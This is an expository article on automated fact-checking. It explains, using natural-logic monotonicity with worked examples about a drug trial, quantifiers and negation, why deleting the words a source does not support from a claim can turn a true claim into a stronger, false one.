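# When removing unsupported words from a claim creates a new false claim

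## Claims, sources and what deletion leaves behind

Automated fact-checking compares statements, often written by a language model, with a text that serves as evidence. Besides judging the whole statement, many systems mark the words that the evidence does not support, split the statement into smaller ones, or delete the unsupported part and keep the rest. Deleting words usually makes a sentence claim less. But in some sentences, most clearly those with "no", "every" or "if", deletion makes the claim stronger, and the shortened version can be false even though the original was true.

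Suppose a source reports that two of the 200 patients in a drug trial had seizures but does not give their doses. A model summarising the trial writes, "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure." This is true only if both patients took the lower dose, which the source does not establish. A checker will identify "on the higher dose" as the unsupported part. Deleting those words leaves "No patient had a seizure", which the source contradicts.

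If the sentence instead read "Some patients on the higher dose had seizures", the source would have the same gap and a checker would mark the same four words. But deleting them would leave "Some patients had seizures", which the source supports. Whether the deletion does harm depends on whether the sentence begins with "some" or "no", and the checker marks neither word. Logicians study this difference under the name of monotonicity.

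### Supported, contradicted and merely unsupported

Here, a claim is a sentence that someone checks against a source, which is a text or body of evidence. The source supports the claim if it entails it, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the source is true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) explains entailment in terms of possible worlds: a text entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world where the whole text is true, with the meanings of the words held fixed. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" in this sense, although the grammatical form of the two sentences does not guarantee it. To show that a source does not entail a claim, it is enough to find one possible world where the source is true and the claim is false. For the trial, this can be a world where one of the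 two seizure patients took the higher dose.

A source contradicts a claim when it entails that the claim is false. A claim is unsupported when the source does not entail it, either because the source contradicts the claim or because it leaves the claim open. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states formally that, for reference answers R and a claim c, R ⊭ c is strictly weaker than R ⊨ ¬c. Natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text bears on another, usually has separate labels for entailment, contradiction, and claims that the text leaves open ("neutral").

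Entailment runs in one direction, from the source text to the claim, and it applies to the whole claim. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the guidelines for early shared tasks, under which annotators must reject a sentence if it includes parts they cannot infer from the text. A single unsupported phrase is therefore enough to get a claim rejected, even if the text supports the rest. Deleting the phrase seems like the natural fix.

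Under the same guidelines, a very probable inference counts as an entailment, and NLI datasets have generally followed what annotators find natural instead of strict logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". Their example is "Some students managed to pass the exam", which strongly suggests, but does not entail, that some students failed. Strict entailment is the useful sense for judging deletions, because anything a true claim strictly entails must also be true. Numbers are read as exact here, so "two of the 200 patients" means exactly two, as it would in a trial report.

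An unsupported claim need not be false. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. One claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. Because people can hold two citizenships, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. *WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares sentences from Wikipedia with the web articles they cite. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in their dataset are true but not backed by the cited article.

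Product documentation can be less precise about this. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, which documents a tool for flagging unsupported text in model answers, defines the problem as output that is "non-factual or inaccurate" relative to the source material. In one example, a summary names a patient Kevin where the source has Jane. The definition fits this error because the source contradicts the name, but it doesn't fit a claim that the source doesn't address.

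In the seizure case, the distinction determines how much harm the deletion does. If both patients took the lower dose, the original claim was true, though this source didn't prove it, and the deletion made it false. If one of them took the higher dose, the claim was already false, and the deletion made it more sweeping.

### Two questions to ask of a remainder

A span is a run of consecutive words inside a claim or an answer, and the remainder is the sentence or answer left after deleting a span. If the source entails the remainder, the new sentence has backing. The source may itself be wrong, but comparing the remainder with it can't detect that. If the original claim entails the remainder, the edit only took content away.

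The two answers are independent, so the examples below cover all four combinations. Each example deletes "on the higher dose". The source is the same as before and does not mention whether any seizure was fatal. All four original claims are unsupported.

| Original claim | Remainder | Does the source entail the remainder? | Does the original claim entail it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients on the higher dose had seizures. | Some patients had seizures. | Yes | Yes | A weaker claim with support |
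| Exactly two patients on the higher dose had seizures. | Exactly two patients had seizures. | Yes | No | A new claim that happens to have support |
| Some patients on the higher dose had fatal seizures. | Some patients had fatal seizures. | No | Yes | A weaker claim, still unsupported |
| No patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | No patient had a seizure. | No | No | A new claim without support, and here a false one if the source is right |

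People who design systems that delete unsupported words have the "some patients" case in mind. In the "fatal seizures" case, the deletion did no harm but did not go far enough. Removing "fatal" as well would give a supported sentence.

"Exactly two" is an odder case, because the original claim leaves open how many patients on the lower dose had seizures and so does not entail a total of two for the trial. The remainder is correct only because the source contains that total. It still serves a reader who wants facts about the trial, but it misinforms one who wants to know what the model asserted, since the model never made that statement.

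With "no patient", the error left by a deletion can be harder to notice than it is here. If the claim had been "No patient on the higher dose had a rash", and the source did not mention rashes, deleting "on the higher dose" would have left "No patient had a rash". The source neither supports nor contradicts that sentence, which now covers all 200 patients instead of one group.

Deleting words from an unsupported claim cannot make it supported if the deletion makes the claim stronger. For example, deleting "on the higher dose" from "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" leaves "No patient had a seizure", which entails the original claim. Let S be the source, C the original claim and R the claim left after the deletion. If S ⊨ R and R ⊨ C, then S ⊨ C. But C is unsupported, so S cannot entail R.

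If a checker wrongly flags a claim that the source supports, a deletion that passes the second question still leaves a supported sentence, because if S ⊨ C and C ⊨ R, then S ⊨ R.

Researchers have set similar pairs of tests for edits, though the second test is rarely the same as this one. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) require that a corrected claim be supported by the evidence and that it address the error in the original. Changing "France is in South America" to "France is a republic" would meet only the first requirement, while changing it to "France is in Europe" would meet both. The original claim entails neither new sentence, which is acceptable because a correction is supposed to add new content. A deletion, however, should leave a claim that says less than the original.

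Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built *RARR*, a system that looks up evidence for a model's answer and revises the answer to fit. They score each revision on attribution, which is the share of the revised text that the evidence supports, and on preservation. They point out that attribution is not enough alone, since an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the answer with a retrieved document. Preservation guards against that, but it does not test entailment. It depends partly on human raters judging whether the original and revised texts have the same intent, and the raters are told to ignore differences in factual detail. For example, two passages that put the budget of Britain's National Health Service at £176.5bn and at £118bn count as very similar.

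The other part of preservation is one minus the ratio of character edits to the original's length. By this formula, the good deletion in the seizure pair scores about 0.58 and the bad one about 0.56.

### Where deletion enters, and why systems favour it

Deletion can enter fact-checking at several points, even when a system only marks words. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), for instance, uses a prompt to find the smallest spans in a sentence that someone could change or delete to make it consistent with a given text. A person or program that sees "on the higher dose" highlighted may still treat the rest of the sentence as supported, as if the highlighted words had been deleted.

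Other systems split a claim or an answer into sub-claims, smaller claims that a verifier (a model that judges whether a source supports a claim) can check one at a time. A sub-claim that leaves out a qualifying phrase is in effect a remainder. Kamoi and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia. According to the original sentence, Dominique Van Roost was the only Belgian player ever to have ranked in the top ten before Clijsters and Henin established themselves at the top of women's tennis. The automatic split dropped the "before" clause and produced a sub-claim that Van Roost was the only such player in Belgian history. They correctly list the case among errors of missing information, but the omission also created a claim that is not in the original sentence.

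Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the second question as a standard for splitting. If the original text is true, every claim extracted from it must be true. They also show how lost context can mislead a later check. For example, a system might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. A fact-checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and judge the claim false, although that evidence does not contradict the original sentence.

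Finally, some systems edit a model's output before people read it. *HaloProbe* (2026) marks objects that are mentioned in an image caption but absent from the image, then instructs a language model to remove them, add no new ones and leave the rest of the caption unchanged. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), the system removes the claims it rates as unreliable from its first answer. A Microsoft blog post by katelynrothney (2024), *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, describes a commercial system that rewrites an unsupported sentence if the source contains relevant information and may delete the sentence if it does not.

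The case for deleting unsupported words rests largely on the faults of the alternatives. In *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) note that replacing a wrong name or figure works only if the source contains a suitable substitute, and that free rewriting may add new errors. In their example, a news summary has oil prices languishing "at $28 a barrel for much of the year", a figure that isn't in the article. An entity-swapping system finds no replacement and changes nothing. A rewriting system puts in $37.60, which the article gives as the price on a single day. Their own system deletes the figure, leaving the claim that oil prices languished for much of the year.

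Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) similarly argue in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that rewriting creates a new opportunity to be wrong, whereas "deleting the offending statement is safe and discards information". They mean whole statements, for which this is mostly right, because an answer that asserts several independent things entails each of them. But deleting a whole statement can also remove supported information. In one of their examples, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", the source supports the sentence length but not the date, and deleting the statement loses both. Cutting only the unsupported words avoids this loss, and it is still safe when the words are one of two halves joined by "and". It is not safe to cut "on the higher dose" from a claim about "no patient on the higher dose", because the claim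 then covers every patient.

Deletion can introduce new content even though it adds no words. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examines a related problem in summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source. These summaries can mislead, for example by keeping a pronoun but omitting the person it referred to, or by keeping a sentence but omitting the one that completed its point.

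Grammar can also make a deletion look safe. To build test cases, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) removes "optional" parts of evidence sentences, such as prepositional phrases and modifiers. It defines a part as optional if the sentence stays grammatical without it and keeps its meaning, apart from the information removed. Both seizure sentences stay grammatical without the prepositional phrase "on the higher dose", but removing it from the one with "no" changes the meaning of what remains. The katelynrothney post warns that filtering can leave incoherent text, which any reader would notice, but "No patient had a seizure" is coherent and shows no sign of the change.

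## When removing words keeps a sentence true

The set of cars includes all red cars, so deleting "red" from "red car" makes the description more general. Most adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses work like this. A car that has stood outside since last week is still a car, and a patient on the higher dose is still a patient. Linguists call such modifiers intersective because the whole phrase refers to the overlap of two sets, here the patients and the people on the higher dose.

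If "Some patients on the higher dose had seizures" is true, it stays true when "on the higher dose" is deleted, because those patients are still included. The same deletion can make "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure" false, because the sentence then covers all patients, and one who wasn't on the higher dose may have had a seizure.

### Upward, downward and non-monotone positions

Logicians describe this difference by treating the rest of the sentence as a function. "Some ___ had seizures" takes a phrase and returns a sentence, much as 7 + x takes a number and returns a number. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) explains the idea with arithmetic. When x increases, 7 + x increases, −x decreases, and the absolute value of x may increase or decrease.

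In language, the order runs from specific to general instead of from small to large. The notation x ⊑ y means that x is at least as specific as y, so y applies to everything x applies to. Likewise, when x and y are sentences, x ⊑ y means that x entails y, so y is true in every possible world where x is true.

Let f be a sentence with a gap in it. The gap is:

- an upward position if x ⊑ y always gives f(x) ⊑ f(y);
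- a downward position if x ⊑ y always gives f(y) ⊑ f(x);
- a non-monotone position if neither holds in general.

"Some parrots talk" entails "Some birds talk", so the place after "some" is upward. "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk", but not the reverse, so the place after "no" is downward. "Most humans talk" neither entails "Most animals talk" nor follows from it, so the place after "most" is non-monotone.

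Deleting an ordinary modifier makes a phrase more general, which keeps a true sentence true when the phrase is in an upward position. In a downward position, deleting a modifier can make a true sentence false, while adding one keeps it true.

*Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) gives an example in which removing words makes an inference invalid. A text reports that in the past two years there was no confirmed case of "indigenously acquired rabies infection", and someone concludes, "No rabies cases have been confirmed." The conclusion leaves out the restrictions on where and when people caught the disease, so it also denies imported and older cases. A system that compares wording would probably still accept it, because nearly all its words appear in the text.

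A rough test for a downward position in English is whether "ever" or "at all" sounds normal there. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, credits the linguist Bill Ladusaw with observing that these words tend to appear in such positions. "No patient who ever took the higher dose had a seizure" is normal English, while "Some patients who ever took the higher dose had seizures" sounds wrong.

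### Counting reversals in a longer sentence

A word can lie inside several operators at once. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, mention the sentence "Nobody can enter without a valid passport", which entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". To see why, start with the deleted word and work outwards:

1. A valid passport is a passport, so "valid passport" ⊑ "passport".
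2. "Without" reverses the order. Anyone who is without a passport is also without a valid one, so "without a passport" ⊑ "without a valid passport".
3. "Can" keeps the order, so "can enter without a passport" ⊑ "can enter without a valid passport".
4. "Nobody" reverses it again, so "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" ⊑ "Nobody can enter without a passport".

The two reversals cancel out, so "valid" is in an upward position. In general, an even number of reversals makes a position upward and an odd number makes it downward. If any operator enclosing the position is non-monotone, there is no general guarantee in either direction.

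A procedure that van Benthem proposed in 1986, and that Icard and Moss restate, instead works from the whole sentence down to each word. It gives the sentence a plus sign and passes that sign down through the grammatical structure, flipping it wherever an operator reverses the order. The sign that reaches a word is the word's polarity.

The same deletion can make a sentence false when there is only one reversal. "Visitors can enter without a valid passport" might describe a border that accepts expired passports. Deleting "valid" produces a stronger claim, "Visitors can enter without a passport".

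The length of the deleted span also affects whether the sentence stays true. Suppose a source establishes that everyone needs a passport but not that the passport must be valid. Deleting "valid" from "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" leaves a supported sentence. Deleting "without a valid passport" leaves "Nobody can enter", which is unsupported, because the longer phrase is in a downward position, inside "nobody" alone. A checker that marks one word too many or too few can turn a safe deletion into a harmful one.

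### Natural logic before computers

People studied these patterns long before formal notation existed. Van Benthem finds them in Aristotle's syllogisms and in a medieval principle, the *Dictum de Omni et Nullo*, which covered both upward and downward replacement. Mohist logicians in China in the fifth century BC observed that riding a white horse is riding a horse. They also knew of apparent exceptions. For example, robbers are people, but a place with many robbers need not have many people. Van Benthem's explanation is that what counts as "many" can change with the noun.

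According to van Benthem, traditional logicians had no trouble with the inference from "All horses are animals" to "All horse tails are animal tails", but they lacked a systematic account of sentences with several nested quantifiers. Modern textbooks often credit the inference to nineteenth-century logic instead.

The linguist George Lakoff used the name "natural logic" in 1970 for reasoning that works on ordinary sentences without translating them into symbols. Van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia then developed the monotonicity calculus, a set of rules for marking polarity and drawing inferences from it. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a review of experiments on how machines learn word meanings, still defines monotonicity the same way. It also cites evidence that when adults learn an invented quantifier, their progress follows patterns found across human languages, including monotonicity.

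### Seven relations between phrases

The monotonicity calculus deals only with more specific and more general expressions. It cannot show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle", because that depends on nothing being both a cat and a dog. MacCartney and Manning extended the calculus to cover exclusion, in a model they first presented in 2008 and described in more detail in 2009.

MacCartney and Manning start from two sets, x and y, which divide everything into four regions: things in both sets, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. They leave out the nine in which at least one set contains nothing or everything, since people seldom use phrases like "round square cupola". The other seven are the basic relations of their system. The last column of the table shows each relation applied to a claim x and an edited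 version y.

| Relation | How the sets relate | Example | For a claim x and its edited version y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x and y are the same | couch, sofa | Both are true or both are false |
| Forward entailment | x lies inside y | crow, bird | x entails y, but not the reverse |
| Reverse entailment | y lies inside x | European, French | y entails x, but not the reverse |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover everything | human, nonhuman | Exactly one is true |
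| Alternation | No overlap, but some things are in neither | cat, dog | They cannot both be true |
| Cover | They overlap and together cover everything | animal, nonhuman | They cannot both be false |
| Independence | All other cases | hungry, hippo | Neither settles the other |

An edit is sure to keep a true claim true only if the relation is equivalence or forward entailment.

*Natural Language Inference*, MacCartney's doctoral dissertation (2009), describes a method that compares two sentences by changing one into the other through a series of small edits. For each edit, the method first compares the old and new wording without considering the rest of the sentence. By default, a deletion produces forward entailment ("red car" entails "car"), and an insertion produces reverse entailment. MacCartney regards the default for deletions as safe when the deleted words are an intersective modifier,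 one of several items joined by "and", or an independent clause. He notes that most entailment systems of the time relied on a similar assumption, penalising content that appeared only in the conclusion but not content that the conclusion had dropped. Negation and other downward operators could easily mislead these systems.

Some words need their own entries. Deleting "not" produces the negation relation, and words such as "former", "alleged" and "refuse to" each behave differently.

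The method then projects the relation through the rest of the sentence. An upward position leaves it unchanged, a downward position swaps forward and reverse entailment, and a non-monotone position turns both into independence. The exclusion relations have further rules. For example, "French" and "German" are alternatives, but "not French" and "not German" stand in the cover relation, since at least one of them is true of everyone. Exclusion can also disappear. Nothing is both a fish and a bird, but "No fish talk" and "No birds talk" are independent.

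Finally, the method combines the relations from successive edits. Two forward entailments combine into another, and an exclusion followed by a negation also gives a forward entailment. For example, no fish is human, and "nonhuman" is the negation of "human", so "fish" entails "nonhuman".

MacCartney and Manning use these steps to compare "We were not permitted to smoke" with "We smoked Cuban cigars":

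| Edit | Resulting sentence | Relation from the edit alone | After projection | Relation to the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "permitted to" | We did not smoke | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |
| Delete "not" | We smoked | Negation | Negation | Alternation |
| Insert "Cuban cigars" | We smoked Cuban cigars | Reverse entailment | Reverse entailment | Alternation |

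In their system, "we smoked" entails "we were permitted to smoke", so deleting "permitted to" makes the phrase more specific. Negation reverses the direction, so "We were not permitted to smoke" entails the weaker "We did not smoke". Deleting "not" then gives "We smoked", which the original sentence rules out. Adding "Cuban cigars" makes that statement more specific, so it is still ruled out. The final relation between "We were not permitted to smoke" and "We smoked Cuban cigars" is alternation, which means they cannot both be true.

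The first row is questionable if entailment is strict, because people sometimes smoke where it is forbidden. The method takes the relations between words as given, so an error in any of them carries through to the answer.

The same procedure applies to a deletion that a checker might prompt. Suppose it marks "no serious" in "The patient had no serious side effects", and an editor leaves "The patient had side effects". Deleting "serious" first gives "The patient had no side effects", a stronger claim that entails the original, so the relation is reverse entailment. Deleting "no" then negates that stronger claim. Reverse entailment followed by negation gives cover, which means that the original and the shortened sentence can both be true, as they are if the side effects were mild, but cannot both be false. The shortened sentence is therefore a new claim.

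### How joining loses information

Joining two relations does not always give a definite answer. Water is neither gasoline nor petrol, which are the same thing. A knife is neither a pistol nor a gun, and every pistol is a gun. Joining two exclusions can therefore lead to different relations. Of the 49 ways to join two of the seven relations, 17 leave more than one possibility. In computer experiments, MacCartney and Manning joined relations chosen at random and found that all information about how the first expression related to the last was lost after an average of only five joins.

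If every deletion is from an upward position, the original sentence entails the shortened one, however many deletions there are. Mixing deletions from upward and downward positions can leave two sentences, neither of which entails the other. In "Some patients on the higher dose had no serious side effects", deleting "on the higher dose" weakens the claim and deleting "serious" strengthens it. Deleting both leaves "Some patients had no side effects". The original does not entail this, because everyone may have had a mild headache. The shortened sentence does not entail the original either, because the patients without side effects may all have taken the lower dose.

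The order of edits can also matter. MacCartney works through the inference from "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" to "James Dean didn't dance without pants". Two sequences of seven edits correctly end in forward entailment. A third inserts "not" after "refuse" and, by the fourth edit, has lost all information about how the sentences are related, so its answer is useless but not wrong.

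### Tests of the method

MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, tested a program called NatLog that carries out these steps. They used FraCaS, a collection of 346 textbook-style problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from one or more premises. They excluded problems with several premises and a few defective ones, which left 183. NatLog answered 70% of these correctly, compared with 60% for their 2007 version and 56% for always giving the most common answer. It got 43 of 44 right in the section on quantifiers.

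Precision, the share of accepted inferences that were valid, matters more for deciding whether a deletion is safe. NatLog's precision was 89% (67 of 75). Of the eight inferences it wrongly accepted, the premise neither established nor ruled out seven, and it contradicted one. Most of NatLog's other errors were cautious ones, with "unknown" given as the answer for 31 valid inferences.

These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. MacCartney and Manning developed NatLog with FraCaS in mind and corrected by hand the alignments between the words of each premise and those of its conclusion. The sentences were also short, with premises averaging 11 words. On 800 problems from news text, where premises averaged 35 words, precision fell to 70%, and NatLog accepted only about a quarter of the inferences.

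But many of the news problems depended on paraphrase or on knowledge about the world, which the method is not designed to handle. They also required many edits, and NatLog needed another program to align the sentences. Deleting words from a claim is an easier task, because the removed words are already identified and the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

### What a deletion can do to a claim's support

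Monotonicity determines when deleting unsupported words can help. Let C be a claim that a source does not support, and let R be what remains after deleting an ordinary modifier from C.

Deleting a modifier from a downward position leaves a remainder R that entails the original claim C, so if C is unsupported, R must be unsupported too. Deleting more words from downward positions does not help, since each deletion makes the claim stronger.

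If the modifier was in an upward position, C entails the weaker claim R, which is true in every world where C is true and usually in others. The source supports R only if R is also true in every world where the source is true and C is false. Whether it is depends on the source, so a verifier has to check R again.

In the seizure trial, two patients had seizures, but the source doesn't establish which dose they took. "Some patients on the higher dose had seizures" would be false if both took the lower dose. Deleting "on the higher dose" repairs the claim, because "Some patients had seizures" is true whichever dose they took. Deleting the same words from "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure", which could be true, leaves "No patient had a seizure", which the source contradicts.

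The same reasoning covers claims that start out supported or contradicted, as long as the source does not contradict itself:

| Status of the claim | After a deletion from an upward position | After a deletion from a downward position |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Supported, left open or contradicted |
| Left open | Supported or left open | Left open or contradicted |
| Contradicted | Supported, left open or contradicted | Contradicted |

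A wrongly flagged claim is therefore at risk only in the right-hand column. If the source did establish that both seizure patients took the lower dose, it would support "No patient on the higher dose had a seizure". If a checker missed this and prompted an editor to delete "on the higher dose", the editor would replace a supported claim with a contradicted one. In non-monotone positions, a deletion can change a claim's status in any way.

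Deleting the restriction doesn't weaken a claim of this kind. An editor has to replace "no" with "at most two", although a checker would mark "on the higher dose" as the unsupported part. The result, "At most two patients on the higher dose had seizures", follows from the original claim, and the source supports it.

### Assumptions and limits

MacCartney and Manning concede that their method is weaker than standard first-order logic. It cannot show that "Not all birds fly" means the same as "Some birds do not fly". MacCartney reports that all six orders of the required edits give a correct but too vague answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) deals with this by adding rules that relate expressions built with two different operators, such as "every" and "some". The method also has no general way to combine several premises, and it does not properly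 handle presuppositions, such as the suggestion in "He didn't admit that he knew" that he did know.

There is also no proof that the method never gives a wrong answer. An anonymous reviewer imagined an adverb that adds no meaning but reverses the order of whatever it modifies. With such a word, the method could reach opposite conclusions depending on the order of the edits. MacCartney knows of no real word like this.

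These limits matter less for deletion than for inference in general. Comparing a claim with its remainder involves only one premise, the claim itself, and the two results about support use only the rules for upward and downward positions. However, both results rest on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the entailment between the claim (C) and the remainder (R) is strict. Research on natural language inference usually uses a looser standard, but the results still hold if that standard applies only between the source and the claim. Suppose a verifier accepts any claim that is at least 90% probable given the source. If R strictly entails C, then R cannot be more probable than C, so a deletion from a downward position still cannot make a rejected claim acceptable.

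Actual judgements may not follow this ordering. Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn that people make systematic reasoning errors, and that a model can score well on tests built from people's judgements by imitating those errors. A verifier could therefore reject the original sentence but accept the shortened one, even though the original makes the weaker claim.

Another assumption is that the system has parsed the sentence correctly. Van Benthem's example "No mortal man can slay every dragon" has two readings, and so does the version with "green dragon". If that version means that no man can slay all the green dragons, deleting "green" is safe, because a man who cannot slay all the green ones cannot slay all dragons. If it means that no man can slay any green dragon, deleting "green" is unsafe, because it extends the claim to dragons of every colour. The words are the same in both readings, so polarity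 depends on sentence structure, which a list of marked words does not contain.

The results also assume that the deleted words only narrow what they modify. A fake vaccine is not a vaccine, so deleting "fake" does not make the claim more general. MacCartney and Manning traced several of their 2007 program's errors to the way it treated "former" as an ordinary modifier. Even when a deletion is logically valid, the shorter sentence can mislead. Van Benthem asks whether "They verbally attacked the president" implies "They attacked the president". In the broad sense of "attack" it does, but a reader who sees only the shorter sentence will probably imagine physical violence.

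## Negation, quantifiers and conditionals

An editor could also damage the claim "No patients on the higher dose had seizures" by deleting "no" instead of "on the higher dose". This leaves "Patients on the higher dose had seizures", which is the opposite claim.

In "No patients on the higher dose relapsed", "no" is an operator, a word or phrase that determines how the rest of the sentence affects whether it is true. "On the higher dose" is a restriction, which limits what the operator applies to. Deleting a restriction from a downward position, where broader wording makes a stronger claim, cannot repair an unsupported claim. Deleting "no" or "not" can, but only if the source contradicts the original claim and so supports its opposite. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the original, it neither supports nor contradicts the opposite. If a checker wrongly flagged a supported claim,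 deleting "not" produces a claim that the source contradicts.

### Negation

Programs that shorten text sometimes delete "not". *Deleter* (Niu, Xiong and Socher, 2019) describes a program that removes up to three words at a time from a sentence. It chooses each deletion using scores from BERT, a language model, for how predictable the words are in context. These scores favour fluent sentences but don't measure whether the shortened sentence agrees with the original. Niu and colleagues report that the program readily turns "i do not love NLP" into "i do love NLP". Crowd workers rated its sentences nearly as readable as those of one human annotator (2.88 against 3.01 out of 5), but the gap was larger for informativeness (2.95 against 3.21).

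They also point out an error in a Google dataset of shortened sentences, which other researchers use as a standard of correct output. In it, "mcdonalds is teaching their employees to say 'no' to fast food" becomes "mcdonalds is teaching to say to fast food". Losing "no" makes this sentence nonsense, so a reader or a fluency score would probably catch the error, but neither would catch "i do love NLP" without the original for comparison.

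A deletion can also leave "not" in place and remove something it applies to. "She did not die of the infection" is true of a woman who died in a car crash. Deleting "of the infection" leaves "She did not die", which is false.

Within the same negated sentence, one word may be safe to delete while another is not. MacCartney (2014), in *Natural logic and textual inference*, uses the example "No state completely forbids casino gambling". Deleting "casino" is safe, because a state that completely forbids gambling also completely forbids casino gambling. "No" and "forbids" each reverse the direction of entailment, and "casino" is in the scope of both, so the reversals cancel out. Deleting "completely", which is only in the scope of "no", leaves "No state forbids casino gambling", which is false if even one state has a partial ban.

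Deleting one of two things joined by "and" is normally safe, but deleting one of two joined by "or" is not. "She smokes and drinks" entails "She smokes", while "Smith or Jones signed" does not entail "Jones signed". Negation reverses this. "She does not smoke or drink" entails "She does not smoke", but "You don't like love stories and sad endings" does not entail "You don't like love stories", because the person may dislike only the combination. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) include this last pair as a non-entailment in the test set presented in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, which they built from crowd workers' sentences and examples in linguistics publications.

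### Quantifiers

A quantifier such as "every" connects a noun phrase with a predicate, and each has its own polarity. In "Every patient on the higher dose recovered fully", the noun phrase is "patient on the higher dose" and the predicate is "recovered fully". The table follows Yanaka and colleagues and, for "not every", MacCartney and Manning. Italics mark the words to delete, and the last column describes a case where the original claim is true but the shortened one is false.

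| Quantifier | Noun phrase | Predicate | Claim | When the deletion makes it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | Upward | Upward | *Some* antibiotics damage hearing. | Most antibiotics don't, so the general claim is false. |
| every | Downward | Upward | Every patient *on the higher dose* recovered. | One patient on the lower dose did not recover. |
| no | Downward | Downward | No patient had a *severe* rash. | One patient had a mild rash. |
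| not every | Upward | Downward | Not every patient recovered *fully*. | Every patient recovered, one of them only partly. |
| most | Non-monotone | Upward | Most patients *over 80* needed oxygen. | Few of the younger patients, who were the majority, needed it. |
| at most three | Downward | Downward | At most three patients *on the higher dose* withdrew. | Two patients withdrew from each of the two dose groups. |
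| exactly two | Non-monotone | Non-monotone | Exactly two patients had *fatal* seizures. | A third patient had a seizure and survived. |

Deleting an ordinary modifier is always safe with "some", so the table shows the effect of deleting "some" itself. "Not every" reverses both polarities of "every", so deleting "on the higher dose" is harmful in "Every patient on the higher dose recovered" but harmless in "Not every patient on the higher dose recovered".

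"Most" describes a proportion of a group, and deleting a restriction changes the group. Suppose a trial has 100 patients, ten of them over 80. Eight of those ten needed oxygen, as did five of the other 90. Most patients over 80 needed oxygen, but only 13% of all patients did. With other numbers, the shorter claim could be true and the longer one false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*, "at least two-thirds of the" has the same polarities as "most". Percentages carry the same risk. If 40% of women over 50 have a condition, deleting "over 50" turns the figure into a claim about all women, which is probably false.

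The encyclopedia analyses "exactly three" as "at least three" combined with "at most three". This explains why claims with exact numbers are hard to edit. Deleting "fatal" from "Exactly two patients had fatal seizures" preserves the "at least" part, since two people with fatal seizures are two people with seizures, but not the "at most" part, since other patients may have had nonfatal seizures.

Yanaka and colleagues also classify the noun phrase after "the" and "both" as non-monotone. "Both patients on the higher dose recovered" might describe the only two people in that group. If "on the higher dose" is removed, a reader has to guess which two patients the sentence is about.

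Deleting a quantifier, or part of one, has less regular effects:

- "Not every patient recovered" becomes "Every patient recovered", its exact opposite.
- "At most three patients withdrew" becomes "Three patients withdrew", which is false if nobody did.
- "Most patients needed oxygen" becomes "Patients needed oxygen", which many readers will take to mean all of them.
- "All patients recovered" becomes "Patients recovered", which is harmless as long as there were any patients.

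### "Only", superlatives and "first"

"Only Jones is a sheep farmer" conveys that Jones farms sheep and that nobody else does. Deleting "sheep" leaves "Only Jones is a farmer", which also implies that nobody else grows wheat. This resembles a deletion under "no", except that the longer claim does not follow from the shorter one. Hoeksema's *Polarity Items in Strawsonian Contexts* explains that Jones could be the only farmer and not keep sheep. The longer claim does follow if we add the premise that Jones is a sheep farmer. The linguist Kai von Fintel called this weaker relation Strawson entailment, after the philosopher Peter Strawson.

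Because of this gap, deleting a restriction under "only" can sometimes repair a claim. Suppose a source establishes that Jones is the only farmer in the village but not what he farms. It does not support "Only Jones is a sheep farmer", but it does support "Only Jones is a farmer". Now suppose a different source lists Jones among several farmers and establishes that none of the others keeps sheep, but again omits what Jones farms. A checker would mark the same word, "sheep", but deleting it would leave "Only Jones is a farmer", which this source contradicts.

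Removing a qualifier from a superlative can also create a false claim. Jones may be the richest sheep farmer without being the richest farmer, and MacCartney gives the example "I climbed the tallest building in Asia", which does not entail "I climbed the tallest building". Financial news contains many such superlatives, such as "the largest fall since 2008". Without "since 2008", the claim is that the fall was the largest ever.

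Ordinals such as "first" do the same. MacCartney contrasts "He is our first black President" with "He is our first president". If a source gives Barack Obama's dates in office but not his race, a checker might mark "black" as unsupported. Deleting the word would leave the claim that Obama was the first president of the United States, which the dates contradict.

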